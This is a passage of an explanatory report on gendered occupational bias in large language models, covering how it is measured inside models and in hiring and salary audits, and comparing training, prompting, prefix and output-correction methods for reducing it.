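# Reducing gendered occupational bias in large language models by editing their internal representations

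## What is gendered occupational bias, and where in a language model can it be found?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns from a very large amount of existing writing, which associates some occupations with women and many more with men. Gendered occupational bias is a systematic difference in how a model links occupations with genders, or in how it treats people of different genders in the same occupation. This bias matters because employers use such models to assess job applicants, and many other people use them to write.

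Two prompts (texts that a user gives to a model) illustrate the two halves of that definition. The first is the start of a sentence, "The nurse said that ...". It doesn't give the nurse's gender, so a model that continues with "he" or "she" has to supply one. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which deals mainly with the 2019 model GPT-2, gives a worked example in which "she" had a 22.4% probability of being the next word and "he" 3.1%, making "she" about seven times as likely. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", "he" became about thirteen times as likely as "she". "Nurse" had a large effect on the pronoun even though, unlike "man", its meaning doesn't include a gender.

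The other prompt is a résumé that signals the candidate's gender through the first name. A tester submits it twice, changing only that name, to see whether the model treats the candidate differently. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with 120 real résumés and common American male and female names. They asked several models, none newer than GPT-4's generation, how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the candidate and what to pay. The models were more likely to choose to hire candidates with female names but mostly offered them lower pay.

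Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, call these settings "gender-assumed" and "gender-given". They had several versions of the model OLMo 3 write short life stories about workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, later training made the stories about men much more varied in content and the stories about women only slightly more varied. When the model supplied the gender, the two sets of stories changed in much the same way, so a test in one setting is a poor substitute for a test in the other.

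### Stereotype pattern and overall skew

Suppose a model writes many stories about nurses, lawyers and mechanics, and women are the main characters in 90%, 50% and 10% of them, respectively. The average is 50%, so the model favours neither gender overall, but it still orders the occupations from most male to most female in the familiar way. This ordering is the stereotype pattern. If the share of women were instead 80% for all three occupations, there would be no stereotype pattern, but there would be an overall skew, which is a tendency to produce or favour one gender across occupations generally.

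Real models often have both an overall gender skew and a stereotyped pattern across occupations. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for story openings about people in 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred each main character's gender from the name. Averaged across occupations, the share of men in every model's stories was lower than in the American workforce, by 14 to 29 percentage points. By contrast, 82% of the stories from the older GPT-2 XL had a male protagonist. They also compared each model's ranking of occupations by share of men with rankings based on labour statistics and on people's ratings of how masculine each job seems, using a coefficient that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The coefficient for people's ratings was between 0.46 and 0.74, and for every model it was higher than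 the coefficient for labour statistics.

The size of a skew depends on whether it is measured against an equal split between women and men, the actual workforce, or people's impressions of the workforce. Gadhia and colleagues say they use labour statistics as a reference, not as a target for models to match. This caution is sensible because a model that exactly reproduced the workforce's gender proportions would have a strong stereotype pattern.

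Both quantities also apply when the gender is stated. A hiring model could prefer women in every occupation, or prefer women as nurses and men as mechanics. Human employers show something like the second pattern. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites résumé experiments in Australia and Sweden in which women had an advantage in callbacks mainly in occupations where they already predominate. An audit that pooled all occupations could miss such a pattern because the opposing preferences would cancel out. Studies of models differ on which gender is favored, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the framing of the task and the wording of the job description may be part of the reason.

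### Harm by portrayal and harm by allocation

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of harm that a biased system can do. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Allocational harm arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. The first prompt risks representational harm, since writing "she" affects how the model portrays nurses but does not put any nurse out of work. The résumé prompt risks allocational harm because the model's output could affect someone's job and salary.

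Stating someone's gender can also lead to harm by portrayal. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research on recommendation letters in which models tended to call female candidates kind and pleasant to work with, and male candidates experts or standouts. Such a letter is itself a portrayal, and it may also affect an allocation if an employer reads it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes more generally that representational harms often contribute to allocational ones, but can be damaging in their own right.

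Researchers have often taken the connection between biased portrayal and allocational harm for granted. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Others measured stereotypes and speculated about an effect on résumé filtering. A developer who evens out the pronouns after "The nurse said that" improves the model's portrayal of nurses, but would need to measure the effect on hiring separately.

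Most of this research also covers only women and men, partly because the labour statistics do. That leaves non-binary people out of the measurements, so a mitigation could fail them without anyone noticing.

### From words to activations

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to each list, drawing partly on earlier tokens. In "The nurse said that", the numbers for "that" can therefore carry information from "nurse" by the upper layers. The list a model computes at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token.

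After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

These are the next-word probabilities, including the 22.4% for "she". The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process to produce longer outputs, such as stories and hiring recommendations.

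Each layer's calculations depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. Unlike activations, which change with the text, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which a property such as gender varies. The idea comes from older systems that gave each word one fixed list of numbers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that in these systems, adding a certain "male to female" vector to the vector for "king" gave approximately the vector for "queen".

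An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, looked for a gender direction in four open models. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's activations over thousands of Wikipedia sentences, and computed the line along which the members of the pairs differed most. If $g$ is a vector of length 1 along that line and $h$ is an activation, the dot product $h \cdot g$ gives the activation's position on the line. The positions of first names broadly matched their use by women and men in the population. Mentioning an occupation also shifted a name's position, which is one way the link between occupation and gender appears inside a model. "Nurse" moved a name towards the female end, and "comedian" moved it towards the male end.

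To check that their line captured gender, An and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. The probes had to tell whether each of 470 names, some of them ambiguous, belongs mostly to women or mostly to men. Depending on the model, one type of probe was right 66% to 77% of the time given the whole activation, and 68% to 81% given only the position on the gender line. With a random line, it did little better than guessing. Most of the gender information that the probe could use therefore lay along one direction, although in Mistral-7B, one of the four models, some was lost when the probe had only the position on the line.

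The survey of linear representations argues that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a particular model, place in that model, definition of the property and set of test data. "The gender direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction specific to those choices. Vig and colleagues also point out that a probe establishes only a correlation. It can read information that the model never uses.

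### From base model to assistant

Training happens in stages, and the bias changes along the way. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first phase of next-word prediction on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter rounds on selected material and long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant.

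Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In OLMo 3 it has three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests with good answers.
- Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and makes the better one of each pair more likely relative to the worse one.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks and rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

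These steps use little data by comparison. For the conversational version with 7 billion weights, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.2 million examples for the first step and 260,000 pairs for the second. Other developers train their models differently. Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), goes through reinforcement learning, then preference optimisation, then a further alignment stage.

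*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) tracked the bias from training text to outputs in an earlier OLMo model. In a sample of the training text, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. The base model under-represented women in most occupations and the finished assistant over-represented them in most, but manual trades remained comparatively male throughout. Gadhia and colleagues found a similar rise in female characters at each step of OLMo 3's post-training. They could not trace it to the fine-tuning data, where female terms were only 7.7% more common than male ones and most mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male.

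### Ways of measuring

An intrinsic measure is a bias score computed from a model's representations or raw word probabilities, such as the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" after "The nurse said that". An extrinsic measure is computed from the answers, texts or decisions that a model produces in a task. The boundary is not always clear. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) observes that, as model development has gained more stages, some task results that once counted as extrinsic are now treated as properties of the model itself.

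A paired test compares a model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in the gender they signal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of thirteen models, reports the percentage of "yes" answers for male applicants minus the percentage for female applicants. This test suits the résumé case, where the prompt signals a gender, but the nurse case requires comparing many occupations.

Names are an imperfect signal because they also suggest things like age, class and ethnicity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways. The choice of cue could even reverse the apparent bias, so one paired test with one list of names is weak evidence.

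### Where one can intervene

A developer or user who wants to reduce the bias can act at five points.

| Point | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text used in training | Add copies of sentences with the genders swapped |
| Weights | The numbers set by training | Train further until "he" and "she" are about equally likely after "The nurse said that" |
| Activations | The numbers computed for the current text | Move an activation along the gender direction while the model runs |
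| Prompt | The text that the model receives | Ask for equal treatment, or delete the name from a résumé |
| Output | The finished answer | Replace "she" with "they" where the gender is unknown |

The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) uses slightly different categories, grouping training data and prompts together as inputs. Representation-level interventions change a model's activations, or the parts that produce them, to alter its behaviour. They belong mainly in the third row of the table, though some rewrite weights so that the model computes different activations from then on.

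One reason to work inside the model is that deleting names has limits. The pain-management paper also mentions research on nine models in which applicants' demographic identity still leaked from the prose of résumés stripped of identifying details. Editing the activations could in principle act on gender regardless of which words conveyed it. This requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has, as does anyone running a model with published weights. A company that uses a closed model through an online interface can usually change only the prompt and the output, apart from any further training the provider allows.

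## How do current models treat men and women in different occupations?

Gadhia and colleagues tested the version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights as a base model and after each of its three post-training steps, so their results show when its treatment of women and men changed. For each of 15 occupations, including carpenter, programmer, nurse and secretary, they prompted the model to write stories of up to 300 words about a worker's skills, background, hopes and daily life. Every prompt specified whether the worker had been to university, and half of the 19,200 stories came from prompts that also stated the worker's gender.

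When the prompt left the main character's gender open, the researchers had a second language model read the story and label the character as male, female or neither. Counting pronouns would have missed many characters, because some stories were in the first person. When the prompt did state a gender, the model's label matched it 90.5% of the time.

### Stories in which the model chooses the gender

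After every post-training step, OLMo 3 was more likely than the base model to write stories with a female main character. Gadhia and colleagues measure the change with an odds ratio. If a share $p$ of the stories about an occupation have a female main character, the odds of a woman are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds ratio is these odds divided by the base model's. It was 2.31 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 after direct preference optimisation and 3.14 after reinforcement learning.

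The same factor can change one occupation a great deal and another hardly at all. Suppose women are the main characters in 20% of the base model's stories about some occupation. The odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and multiplying by 3.14 gives 0.785. Converting back to a share gives

$$\frac{0.785}{1 + 0.785} \approx 0.44$$

so the share of women rises to about 44%. An occupation that starts at 1% only reaches about 3%.

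| Share of women before | Odds before | Odds after (× 3.14) | Share of women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.79 | 44% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.14 | 76% |
| 80% | 4.00 | 12.56 | 93% |

In these examples, the overall skew moves a long way towards women while the occupations stay in the same order. Roughly the same thing happened in OLMo 3. The researchers' plot of the share of women in each occupation shows that the most male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to get a female character. The odds ratios alone can't establish this, because the statistical model behind them assumes that post-training multiplies the odds by the same factor in every occupation, which would preserve the order automatically.

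The differences between occupations were also far larger than the effect of post-training. Relative to artists, the odds that a character was female were 8.21 times as high for secretaries, 0.14 times as high for programmers and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. If half of the artists were women, 89% of the secretaries, 12% of the programmers and 0.6% of the carpenters would be women. A university education roughly doubled the odds that a character was female.

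It is less certain that the skew grew at every step. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.72 to 3.11 after fine-tuning and from 2.14 to 4.62 after reinforcement learning. Both intervals are well above 1, so the post-trained models clearly differ from the base model, but the intervals overlap a good deal. Most of the rise came with fine-tuning, though part of it may be due to a change in the prompts, which gave the base model the opening of a text to continue and the post-trained models an instruction.

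Gadhia and colleagues compared the stories with American labour statistics for 2025. OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to their share of the workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the gap widened with each step. The researchers had chosen the 15 occupations partly by how the base model treated them, which could exaggerate the skew, but the base model also leaned towards women in nearly all of the 84 occupations on their longer list. The researchers cite a 2025 thesis by Konstantina Timoleon that found a similar lean in other models relative to Swiss labour statistics.

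### Where the skew comes from

The base version of the earlier OLMo model that Thaler and colleagues studied under-represented women in most occupations. According to Gadhia and colleagues' summary of the study, that version amplified the gender associations in its training text. OLMo 3's base model, by contrast, already leaned towards women, and post-training strengthened that lean. In both cases, post-training changed the overall skew much more than the stereotype pattern.

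Nobody has found the cause of the push towards women. OLMo 3's fine-tuning data doesn't seem to explain it, but Gadhia and colleagues classified the gender of workers only in the users' requests. Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the answers, so the genders of workers in the answers could still be part of the explanation.

The results also depend on whether a model has to invent a character or pick a pronoun. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, gave older models sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by ..." and compared the probabilities of "him" and "her". GPT-4o favoured "him" by 0.72 to 0.27, and GPT-4 Turbo by 0.59 to 0.40. OLMo 3 had to invent a character, and its prompt included an instruction to fill in missing details, with gender and ethnicity as examples. This might have encouraged it to write about someone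 other than a man.

### Stories about people whose gender is stated

When the prompt stated the character's gender, post-training changed how varied the stories were. Gadhia and colleagues measured this by comparing the content of stories written from the same prompt. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training increased the variety of stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the step. Stories about women became 0.27 standard deviations more varied after fine-tuning, but after the two later steps they were not clearly more varied than in the base model. After the last step, stories about men were more varied than those about women by about half a standard deviation. This bias is subtle because the stories about women can be much alike without any one of them being insulting.

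Post-training made the tone of the stories less positive for both genders, but the drop was smaller for women. The researchers also measured "regard", or how favourably a text portrays someone's social standing. In the base model, regard was 0.20 standard deviations higher for women, but the difference between teachers, who had the highest regard, and mechanics, who had the lowest, was about ten times as large. Comparing stories about female teachers with stories about male mechanics would therefore mostly measure the prestige of the jobs.

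### Résumés that models write and then screen

*Automating Inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in November 2026, examines hiring. The researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, an average of 60 for each model and occupation. They then had models score the candidates and recommend salaries. Antipov's Russian news report on the paper, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned gender in the prompts, and their design separated the effect of a résumé's wording from the effect of the later evaluation.

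The bias began when the models wrote the résumés. Antipov reports that they more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that seldom earn a promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, and trained a classifier to guess which gender each résumé was for. It was right 81% of the time. Deleting the name from an AI-written résumé is therefore a weak safeguard, because the writing style can still reveal the gender.

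Stanford University (2025) describes research in Nature in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical men and women from the same information. The résumés presented the women as younger and less experienced than the men. ChatGPT also gave older men higher ratings.

In the PNAS audit, models were also biased when they evaluated résumés. Antipov reports that they could score the same résumé differently when only the stated gender changed, and that the résumé's wording also affected the score. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model scored it. Giving the models detailed facts about education and experience made the résumés more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring.

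### How opposite gaps average out to zero

The models scored female candidates about 2.7% lower than male candidates in occupations where women are at most 10% of the workforce, and higher by about the same amount where women are more than 80% of it. The average gap across all 98 occupations was close to zero.

Suppose that an employer uses such a model to screen 100 applications from mechanics and 100 from nurses, and that the gaps are exactly −2.7% and +2.7%. The average is zero, although the model treats women and men differently in both jobs. With 150 mechanics and 50 nurses, it is

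$$\frac{150 \times (-2.7) + 50 \times 2.7}{200} = -1.35$$

and the model appears to be biased against women. With 50 mechanics and 150 nurses it is +1.35, and the same model appears to be biased against men. The result of a pooled audit therefore depends on which jobs the auditor included, and in what numbers.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, comments on the audit. He describes the models as a mirror of the labour market that penalises whichever gender is already in the minority, and recommends auditing each occupation separately. Human employers in the Australian and Swedish résumé experiments behaved in a partly similar way.

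A gap of 2.7% is small, but if many candidates score close to the cutoff for a shortlist, even a small gap will exclude a noticeable number of them. In the hiring simulation, women in occupations that are less than 10% female were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. If half of the men passed, for example, about 45% of the women would. These figures come from simulated hiring in English, so they don't measure how many people have missed out on a job this way.

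Instructing the models to be gender-neutral made almost no difference. Carrasco Farré reports that instructing them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, and Antipov reports that this happened regardless of the occupation. The instruction to favour women replaced a small bias that varied between jobs with a much larger overall skew towards women.

### Pay and salary advice

The bias in pay did not average out in the same way. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women than for comparable men, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. Antipov reports that the difference could reach about $186 in occupations with an especially wide gender pay gap.

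The researchers repeated the salary test using male and female names instead of stating gender explicitly. In occupations with a wide pay gap, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women than for men, while GPT 5.4 recommended higher salaries for women.

Job seekers also ask chatbots what salary to request. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports on a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, which found that the same candidate received very different salary advice depending on gender. This bias can do harm even if the employer never uses AI, because a candidate who treats the suggested figure as objective may ask for less, and has no way of knowing what the model would have told someone of another gender.

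Hiring and pay need separate tests because they can favor different genders. In the experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues, hiring decisions favored women but pay favored men.

### Why audits disagree about who is favoured

An earlier study also found that AI models can favour women in hiring. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on real, anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, and found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry, most clearly in healthcare. Gadhia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that post-training can overcompensate for an earlier bias against women. The PNAS audit suggests another possible reason for the healthcare result, since many healthcare jobs are done mostly by women.

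Carrasco Farré thinks earlier studies contradicted one another because opposite gaps cancelled out. That is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't fit every case. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested models on Mexican CVs and found a bias in favour of women for chief financial officer, which is not a stereotypically female job. If models simply penalised whichever gender was in the minority, they would have favoured men.

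Results also depend on whether models compare candidates directly or assess them separately. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes an experiment in which models chose between a man and a woman with matched qualifications. They picked the candidate with the female name more often across a range of professions, but the results were closer to parity when they assessed résumés one at a time. One plausible reason is that a choice between two equal candidates forces the model to break a tie. If it scored one of them a twentieth of a point higher on a ten-point scale, the two ratings would usually be the same after rounding to whole numbers, but that slight difference could decide every direct comparison.

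When a model compares two candidates, the order in which they appear can also affect its choice. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) examines this effect alongside gender. If a model tends to choose the first candidate and the auditor usually lists the woman first, the preference for first place will look like a preference for women. Auditors can avoid this by running every pair in both orders, but an employer who runs each pair only once may get a result that depends on the order.

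Audits also disagree because they signal gender in different ways. GPT 5.4's reversal on pay appeared when the researchers used names. Names can also suggest ethnicity, and models may treat men of different ethnicities differently. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports on a study of five leading models that favoured female candidates and disadvantaged Black men. Comparing all women with all men would hide how much of the difference came from the treatment of Black men.

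The results can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In hiring experiments by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, adding realistic details about the employer led models to favour women. The choice of model can matter too, as the six in the PNAS audit did not all behave alike. A finding that "AI favours women" or "AI favours men" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, the occupations, how gender was signalled and which model was tested.

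Some audits may also find no bias because their tests are too weak to detect it. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, attributes part of the confusion to studies that test only one condition and rarely confirm that their method can detect bias. An auditor could check this by instructing a model to favour one gender slightly and seeing whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, a result of "no difference" is weak evidence that the model is fair.

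## How well do training, prompting and output correction reduce the bias?

Developers can also try to reduce these biases by retraining the model, changing the prompt or correcting the output. An internal edit is only worth using if it works better than these methods, or works as well and takes fewer resources. Most of the evidence comes from small, older models answering benchmark questions, so it is better for comparing the methods than for predicting how a current hiring product would behave.

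### Swapping the genders in training text

Counterfactual data augmentation starts with ordinary text and a list of gendered words. A program replaces each listed word with its counterpart, so "He is a mechanic" becomes "She is a mechanic", and the developer trains the model further on the result. Some developers use only the swapped sentences, while others keep the originals too, so that each occupation appears equally often with each gender.

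Swapping can also fill gaps in real data. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses biographies of attorneys and paralegals. Of the 291 paralegals in its test set, 243 were women, so the researchers edited the biographies to get the mix of genders they needed. They left out any biography that their software couldn't rewrite in male, female and neutral versions.

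Mechanically swapping gendered words can produce unnatural text, and training on that text can make the model worse at language. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) measured both stereotyping and language ability with the benchmark StereoSet. Its stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotypical text to an anti-stereotypical one, so 50 means no preference. Its language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful text to a meaningless one.

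| Model | Further training | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 | Swapped text | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | Swapped text with added context | 56.1 | 75.3 |
| BERT | None | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT | Swapped text | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT | Swapped text with added context | 57.8 | 78.7 |

For the version with added context, a larger model rewrote each swapped sentence more naturally, and the researchers discarded the 30% for which the smaller model's uncertainty was highest. This restored most of the lost language ability, but most of BERT's preference for stereotypes remained. The largest model they tried had only about a billion weights.

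Balancing the training text may also miss the cause of the bias, since Gadhia and colleagues couldn't trace OLMo 3's skew towards women to its fine-tuning data.

### Training on less biased answers

Direct preference optimisation, one of the post-training steps in OLMo 3, can also target bias. For a question $x$, the developer supplies a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. If $\pi$ is the model during training and $\pi_0$ is a copy from before training, the model learns by minimising

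$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built *GenderAlign*, a dataset of about 8,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse answer to the same question. They took sexist sentences and passages about gender from existing datasets and books, and had GPT-3.5 write a question about each, with an unbiased answer. A version of Llama 2 without safety training then answered the same question, and its reply became the worse answer. Human reviewers found that 99.7% of the better answers were free of gender bias, but only 50.4% of the worse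 ones were biased. About half of the pairs therefore taught the model to prefer better-written answers rather than less biased ones.

Reviewers ranked the trained model's answers well above the original's, but the questions came from the same collection as the training data. Although the answers read as much less biased, most of the occupational stereotype pattern survived. The researchers measured the correlation between the probability the model gave to female pronouns for an occupation and the actual share of women in it. The average size of this correlation fell only from 0.434 to 0.372 in the model with 7 billion weights, and from 0.592 to 0.546 in the one with 13 billion.

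The preference pairs also need to suit the task. In *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite biased Chinese sentences. Preference data from another project raised its score only from 0.218 to 0.223, while their own method reached 0.286. The score measures how many phrases a rewrite shares with a reference text, so it is only a rough guide to whether the bias is gone.

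### Eight methods compared on full answers

Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared four prompting methods and four training methods by the answers that models gave, not by their word probabilities. The prompting methods were:

- Self-Awareness, which adds a warning about bias to the question.
- Self-Reflection, which asks the model to check its first answer for bias and answer again.
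- Self-Help, which has the model rewrite the prompt to avoid bias and then answer the new version.
- Chain-of-Thought, which tells the model to think step by step in order to avoid a biased answer.

The training methods used were supervised fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical answers, direct preference optimisation, Safe RLHF and Task Vector. Safe RLHF is reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to be biased, then subtracts the resulting change from the original model's weights.

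One of the two tests, BBQ, asks questions that the model doesn't have enough information to answer, and covers nine kinds of bias, including gender. The Bias-Free Score is the share of answers that avoid the stereotype:

$$\text{Bias-Free Score} = \frac{N_{\text{anti}} + N_{\text{unknown}}}{N_{\text{stereo}} + N_{\text{anti}} + N_{\text{unknown}}}$$

Suppose a model is asked whether the man or the woman in a story is the nurse, and the story doesn't give the answer. "The man" and "I can't tell" both count as bias-free. A model that always answered "the man" would score 100%, despite treating the two genders differently every time. A model that always picked the man or the woman at random would score about 50%.

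The other test, FairMT-Bench, uses five-turn conversations and scores the last reply as biased or not. The table gives average percentages for the four ordinary chat models on which the researchers tried all eight methods.

| Method | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 58.0 | 68.9 |
| Self-Awareness | 66.1 | 91.4 |
| Self-Reflection | 75.5 | 86.5 |
| Self-Help | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Chain-of-Thought | 81.2 | 95.1 |
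| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| Task Vector | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 44.2 | 59.5 |

Prompting generally worked better than training. Chain-of-Thought had the best score in most of the individual comparisons, including those with two reasoning models and GPT-4o mini. Self-Help did well on the short BBQ questions but much worse on long conversations, where rewriting the prompt sometimes changed its meaning. The fine-tuning average on BBQ is uncertain because the paper gives Mistral's score as 81.17 in one place and 41.17 in another. The lower figure would lower the average to 46.0.

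Task Vector was the only training method competitive with prompting on BBQ, but it reduced the models' general ability. Llama 3.1's accuracy on a two-choice test of everyday cause and effect fell from 94% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The other training methods barely changed general ability.

Preference training generalised to kinds of bias that were missing from the training data. Preference training on the 993 gender examples alone worked about as well as training on all the available kinds of bias, whereas supervised fine-tuning needed the full mixture to generalise best. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gender examples may have been of higher quality or may have touched on other biases indirectly. Most of these training runs improved Llama 3.1, but almost all of them made Qwen2.5 worse.

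How well prompting works also depends heavily on the wording. On BBQ, Llama 3.1 scored between 52.6% and 95.5% with the four prompts, compared with 52.4% with no mitigation. Anti-bias prompts did little in the PNAS hiring audit and failed in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring experiments.

### When step-by-step reasoning helps

The Chain-of-Thought prompt in BiasFreeBench combined reasoning with a request to avoid bias. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning without that request by adding only "Let's think step by step" to questions about gender from four benchmarks. Each question offered a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and a version of "cannot be determined", which was always correct.

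Reasoning mainly helped the two models that abstained least often on BBQ. Llama 3 8B chose "cannot be determined" 43% of the time without reasoning and 76% with it, and Mistral 7B went from 64% to 95%. The three Qwen models already abstained on at least 97% of the BBQ questions. On the other benchmarks, reasoning usually made them abstain less. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 78% to 69% on StereoSet, and QwQ, which was trained specifically to reason, fell from 85% to 68% on SocioEconomicQA.

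Some of the gains may come from the tests having appeared in the models' training data. SocioEconomicQA was the only benchmark released after the training cutoffs of all five models, and the only one on which their reasoning contained openly biased statements. On BBQ, the models sometimes reproduced text from a different version of the question, which suggests that the benchmark was in their training data.

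The researchers labelled 257 reasoning texts by hand and used classifiers to label another 27,308. Logically sound reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before abstentions. The difference was that the reasoning before abstentions mentioned that the model lacked the information to answer. Asking a model whether it has enough information may therefore reduce bias more than simply asking it to reason.

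They also examined attention heads in the three Qwen models. These are parts of a layer that determine how much the calculation at one token draws on each earlier token. Certain clusters of heads gave more weight to the stereotypical words before a stereotypical answer, and to the opposite words before an anti-stereotypical one. Reasoning made attention more balanced overall but did not consistently weaken this pattern in these heads. These correlations don't establish that the heads caused the answers.

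Finally, the researchers trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether the model would give a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one or neither. Most probes were accurate, with or without reasoning, even in layers where attention showed little bias. Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias stays in the model and that reasoning corrects it only superficially. The probe result is weak support for this, because probes could also predict an unbiased model's next answer from its activations.

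### Learned prefixes

A developer can train a prefix instead of searching for the right words. A prefix is a set of vectors that the model processes before the user's text, as if they were extra tokens. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 of these vectors. For Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix has 204,800, or about 0.003% of the model's size. Training the prefix doesn't change the model's own weights.

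Training the prefix requires a less biased model to imitate. The first stage trains the prefix to make the original model reproduce the less biased model's answers. Preference training then adjusts the prefix so that the original model favours those answers over its own. The researchers used 1,000 prompts about people in various professions, and measured the share of generated sentences that contained a gendered word and the gap between the probabilities of male and female pronouns.

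In one test, the prefix cut the share of sentences with gendered words from 0.66 to 0.01, but the gap in pronoun probabilities fell only from 0.63 to 0.49. The model almost stopped mentioning gender but kept much of its underlying bias, which could matter in a task that forces it to choose between genders. The prefix also made the text much more repetitive on a set of prompts designed to provoke toxic language. A plain instruction to "generate fair and unbiased responses" had little effect on either measure of bias.

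### Adjusting the final word probabilities

A developer can also leave the model alone and change the scores that it gives to possible next words. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, runs the model twice, with and without the part of the prompt that may trigger a stereotype. If the scores are $z_{\text{with}}$ and $z_{\text{without}}$, the simpler of the paper's two methods computes

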